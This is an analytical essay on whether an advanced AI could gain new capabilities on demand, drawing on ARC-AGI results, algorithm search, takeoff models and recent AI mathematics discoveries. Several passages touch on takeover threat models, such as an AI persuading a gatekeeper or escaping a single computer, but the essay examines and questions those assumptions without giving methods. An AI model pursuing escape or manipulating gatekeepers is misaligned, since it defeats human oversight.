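Chollet himself used the theorem in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, to argue that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", because no problem-solving algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. He held that human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He argued that if intelligence depends so much on a particular body, environment and upbringing, nobody can increase it without limit just by tuning the brain.

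Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). We live in a "low-entropy universe", he wrote, where the future resembles the past in ways that a short description can capture. Some methods of prediction are more general than others in such a universe, and he illustrated this with coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular biased coin and useless for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at

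(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a 151/227 chance of heads on the next flip, or about 67%. Within a couple of hundred flips, the rule does about as well on the 73% coin as the specialist does, and it works equally well on a coin that comes up heads 7% of the time. A human is more general still, and would notice a coin that repeats heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only converge on a one-third chance of heads. The extra generality sacrifices little accuracy on the coins for which a simpler rule was ideal. Yudkowsky thinks humans are more general than octopuses in the same sense, since people have walked on the Moon, which evolution never prepared them to do.

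He agrees that any learner needs some experience of a new problem, but says Chollet can't conclude from this that it needs a lot. He suggests that an AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed thousands of years of human play in the same time.

Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, but how much experience a system needs to gain a new capability is a separate, empirical question. A low-entropy universe doesn't guarantee that the amount is small. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, could play as many games as its computers allowed, and found out who had won each one. Most of the more general problems that humans solve don't come with unlimited practice and a reliable score, though Yudkowsky sees no sharp distinction between those problems and Go.

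Chollet's later position is closer to Yudkowsky's. In his textbook he proposes a "kaleidoscope hypothesis", that the world's endless novelty comes from recombining a fairly small number of elements, as a kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few glass beads. Intelligence can therefore extract those elements from experience and recombine them for new situations. Both men now hold that the world has the structure that general learning needs. Chollet still objects that, although deep learning networks extract the elements from enormous amounts of data, a network that only retrieves what it stored in training can't recombine them for a new situation.

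### One threshold or many separate abilities

If recombination is a single ability, then a system that acquires it might get everything else too. Thane Ruthenis defends a similar view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, arguing that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. His main analogy is Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer perform any possible computation if it has enough time and memory. Quite simple machines can have this property, and machines that fall just short of it are far more limited. Ruthenis argues that human thought has it too, with pen and paper to make up for poor memory, so people can model anything that mathematics can describe.

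Ruthenis thinks language models have not crossed the threshold. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj answers 2, although the name almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training data. In his account, training has produced a routine for arithmetic with blanks for names and values, and the prompt fills in the blanks. More abstract routines for solving equations or discussing philosophy work the same way. He thinks models can apply the routines they already have but can't create new ones, and that making them bigger won't change that. He admits that outsiders would struggle to check this, because models have so many routines that testers can hardly think of a problem none of them covers.

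Even if there is such a threshold, crossing it would not give an AI capabilities on demand. A Turing-complete machine can run the best possible chess program, but somebody has to find that program first. Ruthenis acknowledges that people with modern-sized brains spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built civilisations. He fears that an AI could get through the equivalent stage within a few steps of a single training run, because developers would already have given it far more computing power than general intelligence requires. The analogy with Turing-completeness doesn't support this prediction about speed.

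Other writers doubt that intelligence is a single thing a system could acquire. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. They argue that there are vastly many goals and environments, and that any scheme for weighting them into one score would be arbitrary. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance on some tasks with errors that few humans would make. They conclude that one ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as our susceptibility to optical illusions doesn't show that we lack it. Nor does a high IQ score show that a system has the abilities that tend to go with such a score in humans.

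Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that even humans are general. They argue that Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other humans are so bad at it. They would rather judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. They also expect specialists to win, since a system that spreads limited resources over many tasks has less for each, and training on one task can harm performance on another (negative transfer). They conclude that different AIs should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected to the claim about humans in December 2025. They said the brain is general in the sense that it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never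 have enough of these, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Critics of the on-demand assumption argue that machines are limited in the same way.

Separate abilities can still tend to go together. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends "intelligence" as a useful bundle of correlations, like strength. We can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother without believing in an essence of strength, because he would beat her at nearly every kind of lifting. If AI abilities are correlated in this way, success at several tasks is evidence of success at the next. Tests can measure how closely they are correlated.

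### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to measure how well a system adapts to problems it hasn't met. A task in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the test to resist memorisation, so each task has its own rule, the official tasks are secret, and they require no language or cultural knowledge, only basic notions such as objects and symmetry. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

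In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet said that language models' scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The higher score cost over $20,000 per task, and OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks. Chollet nevertheless said that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

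A second version, in March 2025, used rules with more steps. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that the best models scored 3% that May, and it treated any score under 5% as noise. The average person scored 66%, according to an interview in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to *Results* from ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests.

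Models may have learned the format as well as the skill. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports evidence of this in Google's Gemini 3. ARC files store colours as numbers. The testers' prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the numbers, but Gemini's reasoning correctly referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", so its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The official test's tasks would then be new to the model but similar to ones it had trained on. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it.

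ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a few controls, with no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The foundation made only 25 games public and built the private ones to be harder and to work differently. Ten people tried each game without having seen it before, and at least two of them finished it.

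The models tested at launch could hardly play, even allowing for the severe scoring. A player's score on a level is the square of the ratio of a typical human's number of actions to the player's, so taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth only one fifteenth of the total. A model that matched humans on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.1%.

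*ARC-AGI-3* described machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation" and paradigm-shifting innovation as "well outside our reach". Less than six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median human who completed them. The testers had expected AI to need more actions than humans even after it learned to finish the games, and they acknowledge that it didn't. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2, from November, at 100%.

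### Where the ARC-AGI-3 gain came from

Part of the gain came from software. ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the game, used to discard the model's private reasoning after every action and drop the oldest moves when the record grew too long. The model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when they kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model also wrote one-sixth as much text. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. It now reports results from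 both setups.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% (13.3% on the public games) | 38.3% on the public games |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore half right. The adapted setup raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, but replacing Sol with Astra on the standard setup had already added 55 points. If we add the software first and the new model second, the new model still accounts for most of the rise. This comparison probably understates the model's contribution, because the private games are harder than the public ones.

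Neither of OpenAI's two settings includes advice about the games. A harness written for particular games can greatly raise scores on those games without helping on others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. More general software may do better. Strands Agents, which makes tools for building AI agents, reports that Anthropic's later model Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against 30.16% on the standard setup. If that result carries over to unfamiliar games, Opus 5 already had most of the capability in July and needed only elicitation.

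The models also got better at reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's score of 30.2% to its "stronger logical reasoning" and noted that the model had translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Astra went further and invented a compact notation for each game to record object positions, inferred rules and planned moves. Familiarity with the format alone doesn't easily explain such notes.

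Training on similar games could still have helped, and outsiders can't tell how much. The private games were secret, but any developer could have generated thousands of similar ones from the 25 public games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which is compatible with extensive training on such games or none. Separating the two explanations would require testing Astra on games that differ from ARC-AGI-3 as much as ARC-AGI-3 differed from its predecessors.

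It's also unclear why the adapted setup helps so much. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup and 35.2% on the standard one. If the adapted setup helps mainly by preserving long private reasoning, it shouldn't help this much when the model is supposed to do little or no reasoning. The preserved material is hidden even from ARC Prize, so the testers can't inspect it to find out.

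The tests offer some support to both views of intelligence. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 have the same score on the first ARC-AGI test (96.5%) and similar scores on the second (81.7% and 83.9%), but on the third they score 2.55% and 72.44%. ARC Prize lists one result per model, some from adapted setups, so software may explain part of the gap. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still predict this kind of unevenness. Among the best models, high scores on the second and third tests go together. Since September, every listed model that scored above 90% on the second test and has a result on the third has scored above 96% on the third. Ruthenis could take this as a sign of a threshold, but he also held that language models have no fluid intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's performance.

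### From mathematics and code to other work

Developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Several of the superpowers Bostrom lists, such as strategizing and social manipulation, have no such checker, so a system would have to acquire them partly by transfer.

*ARC-AGI-3* casts doubt on transfer between domains, arguing that reasoning models can automate a domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. It says human reasoning isn't tied to domain knowledge in this way. On this view, AI will enter new areas one by one as companies pay for the data and the tools to check answers, starting where the investment brings a return.

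Astra's games suggest a way round this limit. In one test, ARC Prize let it write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for navigation, added others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and compared their predictions with what happened on the screen. A model doesn't need training on a particular game if it can turn the game into a programming problem, because it has practised programming extensively. The same approach should work wherever a short program can represent the situation and the system can quickly check its predictions, though a gatekeeper's state of mind is harder to represent in code.

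This still doesn't show how much reinforcement learning on mathematics and code helps elsewhere, because developers change the data, model size and training methods together. A clean test would take two copies of one model, give only one of them the extra training, and compare them on unrelated work. Zhang, Neubig and Yue came close to this with small arithmetic models, and found that skills carried over only to settings that the original training had touched on.

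Apparent failures of transfer can mislead too. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The contrast looked like an extreme case of strange intelligence, but OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the discarded reasoning. It also pointed out that, with other software, the same model had beaten a random daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended.

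### Learning on the job

A system that lacks a capability might also learn it on the job, as people do. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models can't. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to help produce his show, and rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed small things and improved. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when the session ended.

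He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody will learn to play that way, however good the notes become. He thinks summaries of earlier work have the same weakness. A coding assistant would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032.

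Two people who replied to the essay thought the obstacle was smaller. One, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up the research. Early versions of the solution could be crude, with developers retraining a model on records of its recent work every week, and later every day. His forecast puts the solution after the automation of AI research, so the solution can't also explain how that research came to be automated.

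Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether human learning is so different from AI training. People at work notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI models were worse at judging their own success, especially once training rewarded them for judging themselves successful, and they learned less from each experience. He saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If AI could learn as much as a person from each experience, with the same amount of computing, the computers of the time would already have been enough for vastly superhuman systems. So models either learned less from each experience or needed far more computing to learn as much.

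The ARC-AGI-3 results bear directly on Patel's saxophone example. The old harness treated GPT-5.6 Sol much like his succession of students, because it discarded the model's reasoning after each turn and kept only its notes. When OpenAI's researchers let the reasoning carry over, the score nearly tripled. Astra then learned unfamiliar games using about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. Patel had expected summaries to be brittle outside software engineering, but they worked well here. However, a grid game is much easier to put into words than a saxophone lesson or an editor's taste.

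Astra was efficient in its use of actions but not of money. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, whereas the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. The model had also been trained on far more text than any person could read. For a system in the middle of a plan, the number of actions may still matter most, because real attempts can be slow, expensive or impossible to repeat.

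Astra learns a game by adding to its notes, without changing its trained parameters. Some systems do change their parameters while solving a problem. For example, test-time training briefly retrains a model on the examples in the task at hand. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this method helped reach 53.5% on the first test in the 2024 ARC competition. But an adjustment for one puzzle does not necessarily make a system better at the next. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person only a few minutes, whereas Patel's standard was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

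## Searching for an algorithm the system does not have

A system that can't get a capability from its training or from practice might still search for a method. For example, an AI that needed a faster way to simulate a molecule could write candidate programs and test them until one worked. This is algorithm search, and it has four parts: a space of candidates, a way of proposing them, a test that separates good candidates from bad, and a budget of time and computing power.

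### How many tries a search takes

Suppose the program the system needs is 300 bits long, which is about 37 characters of text, or roughly a line of code. There are 2³⁰⁰ strings of that length, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a blind search might have to try them all.

Now suppose the system knows enough about programming and the problem that each proposal has a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of being right. The search then takes only about 1.1 trillion tries on average. If each try takes a nanosecond, the system finishes in about 18 minutes. If each try means training a small neural network for an hour on one GPU, the search takes over a trillion GPU-hours.

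| Chance that a proposal is right | Tries, on average | At a nanosecond per try | At a GPU-hour per try, on a million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³⁰⁰ (blind search) | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷³ years | 2 × 10⁸⁰ years |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes | 125 years |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 1 million | 1 millisecond | 1 hour |

Knowledge removed 260 of the 300 bits in the second row. Faster hardware can't replace that knowledge, because doubling the speed removes only one bit and a computer a million times faster removes 20. So anyone who claims that a powerful AI would find the algorithm has to explain how it would know where to look, not just that it would search harder.

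The test can supply some of that knowledge. If the 300-bit program consists of ten 30-bit pieces, and the system can test each piece separately, even a blind search needs at most ten times 2³⁰ tries, or about 10 billion, which would take 11 seconds at a nanosecond each. Partial credit helped Sun and colleagues' puzzle-solving model in a similar way, after it had learned nothing while its programs could only pass or fail.

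A poorly designed test can ruin a search. If the test wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a million, a search through a trillion candidates that include only one real solution will produce about a million false successes.

### Two algorithms that contain every method

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that needs no knowledge of where to look. It runs all possible programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length, so a program ℓ bits long gets a share of about 2^(−ℓ). Whenever a program produces an answer, the search tests it. If some program of length ℓ can find an answer and check it in t steps, Levin's search succeeds within about 2^(ℓ+1) × t steps.

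The factor depends on the program's length but not on the problem's size. Theorists usually ignore constant factors, and by that standard Levin's search is as fast as the best possible program. But if the best program is 300 bits long and takes one second, the search could take more than 2³⁰⁰ seconds.

Marcus Hutter reduced the factor to five in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His algorithm starts from a formal specification of the problem and does three jobs at once. It goes through all possible proofs, looking for any which show that some program meets the specification within a stated time limit. It works out those time limits for the input it has to deal with. It spends most of its time running whichever program has the best limit so far. For any program p that provably solves the problem within time t(x) on input x, Hutter's algorithm takes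 at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. If the time limit is quick to compute, then for large enough inputs the algorithm is about five times slower than the best program that anyone could ever prove correct.

The drawback is the size of c, which includes the steps needed to go through every proof up to the length of the proof for p. The number of steps at least doubles with each extra bit, so for a proof of 10,000 bits, less than a page of text, c is more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps.

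Hutter's algorithm is the closest theoretical equivalent of hammerspace, since it contains every provably good method for every problem it can handle. It takes no skill to use, but it is useless in practice. Both algorithms also need a precisely defined problem. Levin's requires a test that a computer can run and Hutter's requires a formal specification, but nobody has either for the problem of persuading a gatekeeper.

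### A simulation in which better searchers see further

A search could go much faster if each discovery improved the searcher. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, simulates this idea. The model represents the space of possible algorithms as an array of numbers, each of which is the "intelligence" of one algorithm. It generates the numbers with a technique for drawing artificial mountain ranges, so neighbouring points tend to have similar values.

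The simulated AI starts at a random point. At each step, its resources grow by 0.1% and it moves to the best adjacent point. Then it examines a block of points around it and jumps to the highest. A more intelligent AI examines a larger block.

niplav ran the simulation once in each of 14 landscapes, the largest with 43 million points, for 2,048 steps. In nine of them the AI's intelligence jumped at least once after the first step, and in one a single jump made it about 16 times more intelligent. The steady growth in resources multiplied them by less than eight over the whole run.

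The five runs without a later jump took place in the five smallest landscapes. The lack of a jump probably reflects the size of those landscapes more than the AI's intelligence. According to the published code, an AI halfway up the scale can see about 16,000 points in either direction along a one-dimensional landscape. The smallest landscape has 8,193 points, so such an AI would see all of it at once and have nowhere better to jump later.

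niplav is frank about the model's faults. Real programs don't lie on a grid, and mountain ranges put good points next to other good points, whereas niplav expects most algorithms to have no intelligence and a very few to have a great deal. In a later comment, niplav no longer endorsed the post much.

For the question of search, the simulation's most serious fault is that the AI can read the height of every point in the block without using any compute. Its test is never wrong, and even the largest landscape amounts to a search of only 25 bits. A real AI looking for a better learning algorithm would have to train each candidate to find out how good it was. The simulation does show that sudden jumps are possible if better searchers see further without using more compute. But the model assumes that they do, and niplav calls the rate at which the block grows pretty much arbitrary.

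### Whether complexity theory limits AI

Some sceptics argue that important problems are too hard for any searcher, however intelligent. They appeal to computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For example, the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour of a list of cities, and every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the list grows.

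The writer Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to the design of minds. Suppose the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2 times (about 1.4 times) as intelligent as the team. The new mind would be about 70% as intelligent as its designer, and progress would stop.

Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that the AI could copy itself, which would produce an equally intelligent mind with almost no effort. Against the wider argument, he says that the theorems mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. By 2007, for example, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities whose length was within 0.0474% of the best possible. He adds that the theory ignores constant factors, so two agents that face the same growth in difficulty can still differ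 enormously in speed, and that either can buy more computers.

Gwern also argues that a small advantage in skill can have large effects. Based on 2016 ratings, the chess program Komodo would score about 94% in a game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If Komodo had a 94% chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

He also replies that an agent can change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow lines that somebody paints on the floor. Spies who can't break a cipher can steal the key, or intercept a computer in the post and tamper with it. This is perhaps his best point, because it means an AI may not need the capability it lacks. But each workaround has its own requirements, such as a person to paint the floor or access to the post.

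Gwern is right that complexity theory doesn't keep AI weak. He concludes that anyone who wants to claim that an AI's abilities are limited needs a much more detailed analysis of its data, algorithms and resources. Anyone who wants to credit an AI with a particular ability needs the same kind of analysis. Good shortcuts for the travelling salesman problem don't guarantee a good shortcut for another problem. Cipher designers try to rule out shortcuts by making sure that a nearly correct key reveals nothing.

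At one point Gwern makes the on-demand assumption himself. He considers an AI that is stuck on a single computer and can't get more resources, and asks "how intelligent could such an AI possibly be if it can't get out?" He is treating the ability to escape as part of what intelligence means, just as Good's definition includes chemistry and persuasion. He therefore assumes that an intelligent AI could get out, which is what he needed to show.

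### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the clearest documented case of an AI system searching for algorithms. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores attempts. Language models read some of the best attempts and their scores, then propose changes to the code. The scoring program runs and scores each new version. A database keeps the promising versions for the next round, along with some chosen because they are different, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

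Google DeepMind reported that thousands of proposals could be enough, whereas its earlier system, FunSearch, had used millions. A search that succeeds within a few thousand tries leaves only about 12 bits to chance. The rest of the information needed to find the algorithm comes from the models' knowledge of code and the partial credit in the scores.

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Abraham Waksman had already brought the number down to 46 in 1970, although some news reports called AlphaEvolve's result the first improvement in 56 years. Waksman's method assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not generally of matrices. It therefore doesn't work for the main theoretical use of a small scheme, which is to multiply large matrices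 by cutting them into blocks that are themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve's scheme does work on blocks, and repeating it on blocks within blocks multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.79 steps, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method. Theorists already had other methods with much lower exponents, so this was a record for one small size and not for large matrices.

Checking the discovery was easy. In the community chat archive for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, one person reports that an ordinary algebra program simplified the necessary polynomials in a few seconds. The same person then got stuck on a proof in Lean, because its algebra tool didn't seem to use the fact that the square of the imaginary number i is −1.

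AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that Google says recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. The developers say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic score.

### The n^2.25 method

The most instructive discovery so far also concerns matrices. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, because the result has n² entries and each entry takes n multiplications. Theorists look for the smallest exponent that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to. They count only multiplications because additions don't affect the exponent.

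For 2-by-2 matrices, the school method takes eight multiplications. Strassen reportedly set out to prove that fewer would not work, but found that seven were enough (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Applying his scheme repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Further ideas brought it down to about 2.371 by 2024. As Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2, the lowest possible value because the result has n² entries. But Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had proved in 2015 that even broad generalisations of the approach behind the records could not get below about 2.308.

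In late September 2026 an internal OpenAI model lowered the exponent to 2.258, and on 2 October OpenAI released its proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. The model had started from polynomial multiplication, where one multiplication can replace several.

The basic trick is to pack two numbers into one and multiply once. For example, multiplying 7 by 3,000,005 gives 21,000,035, which contains both 7 × 3 = 21 and 7 × 5 = 35. This saves nothing by itself, because the packed number has more digits than the two original numbers combined.

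*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) shows how to pack products with almost no extra length. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂ and so on up to P꜀₊₁. We can multiply A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the variable, instead of by each polynomial separately. If we shift the results by the right amounts and add them, the middle terms cancel, leaving A × P₁ at one end and A × P꜀₊₁ at the other. Once we know A × P₁, the differences give us the remaining products one at a time. If c is large enough, there is a gap of zeros between the two ends, and part of one further product fits into it. So c multiplications give c + 2 results, and each packed polynomial is only one coefficient longer than the original.

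Pass then repeats the trick in many variables at once, and arranges it so that it shrinks all the dimensions of a matrix multiplication. This gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, which already beats the old record. For c = 100 it gives 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

OpenAI's proof had shown that such algorithms exist without constructing one, so for a few weeks mathematicians knew there was a method but didn't have it. Shpilka (2026), *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gave an explicit algorithm on 27 October, and Pass published his three days later. In one sense the method had been available since 2002, because Hutter's algorithm would multiply large enough matrices this fast, but mathematicians who had it still didn't know that an exponent of 9/4 was possible.

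Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because the constants in its running time are enormous. Even ignoring the constants, replacing n^2.371 with n^2.25 would multiply two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices only about three times faster. The discovery would not help a system that needed to multiply matrices faster in the next hour.

### The n² method that does not exist

The next question was whether more searching would lower the exponent to 2. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the 9/4 result to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual. They also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients could give a lower exponent, though other ingredients might have.

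On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that any algorithm for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, for n ≥ 2, needs at least n^(9/4) / 2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, that minimum is 500 million, five times the 100 million entries in the result, and this ratio grows with n.

The proof, as Maier describes it, assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and derives a contradiction. Such an algorithm would let us keep compressing networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem proves that these networks can't be compressed beyond a certain limit, so the faster algorithm can't exist.

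OpenAI had the exponent result checked in Lean. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, in which two checking programs accepted all 95,910 definitions and theorems.

Before that November, someone illustrating the powers of a superintelligence could reasonably have said that it would multiply matrices in about n² steps. Nobody had ruled this out, and many experts thought it was possible. It turns out that no such method exists, so no amount of intelligence will produce one. We couldn't have learned this from past failures, because by 2026 people had searched for faster methods for over 50 years without finding the n^2.25 method either, and that one does exist.

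### How often the search succeeds

The matrix results come from a much larger search. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a release of results from an internal model. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, counts 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one solved problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time.

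The successes took little computing. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, gives OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If each failure took the same amount, that is about 32 hours for each success. Some discoveries haven't needed a special effort. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that in May 2026 a chatbot settled the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years, in response to a plain question.

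A critic who asked in 2025 for evidence that AI could find methods people had failed to find for decades now has plenty. The objection still has force against a plan that depends on one particular method. A laboratory can count 372 answers out of 4,000 as a success, whichever ones they are, but a system that needs one specific theorem from a list like OpenAI's by a deadline has about one chance in eleven, unless it has some reason to think that its theorem is one of the easier ones.

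Xie's survey of 38 of the families, chosen for the prominence of their problems, gives some idea of what the model was drawing on. One recurring pattern is the use of established methods in new settings. For example, a 1983 theorem about maps without fixed points helped to settle a famous question about an infinite group. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the great ones of modern mathematics. We would expect this from the arithmetic of search, because a model that knows the literature starts with most of the bits it needs. The discoveries can also help with further searches. Xie reports that one lemma from the release has already led to a new theorem about circuits that wasn't in the original manuscript.

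Even in mathematics, where tests are unusually good, the system can fail to recognise what it has found. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry after the discovery of a sign error. None had been checked in Lean. Correct results can also be missed. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November matrix paper contained a second breakthrough that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. While proving its main theorem, the model had also proved that the work of checking a list for duplicates grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had wanted such a bound since the 1970s. Two outside mathematicians noticed the result after publication. The search had been for a theorem about matrices, and its test could not reward anything else.

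### Byrnes's undiscovered core of intelligence

Finding methods one at a time supplies capabilities one at a time, but the right discovery might supply nearly all of them at once. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has found yet. He expects that once somebody finds it, a small team will be able to build a superintelligence with very little computing power, a "brain in a box in a basement".

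His main evidence is the human brain. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm, built from about 100 million repeating units. The design is simple enough to fit in our genome. Evolution shaped it for life on the African savannah, and people later used it, without any redesign, to invent farming, science and rockets.

Byrnes concludes from this that nobody will need to do research and development before an AI can work in a new area such as industrial design, because an AI with the core algorithm "can just figure it out", as a person can. He points out that someone who tries a new kind of remote-controlled robot gets much better at using it within a few hours. Economists, he says, expect people to do the research and development, while researchers who focus on language models expect AI to do it.

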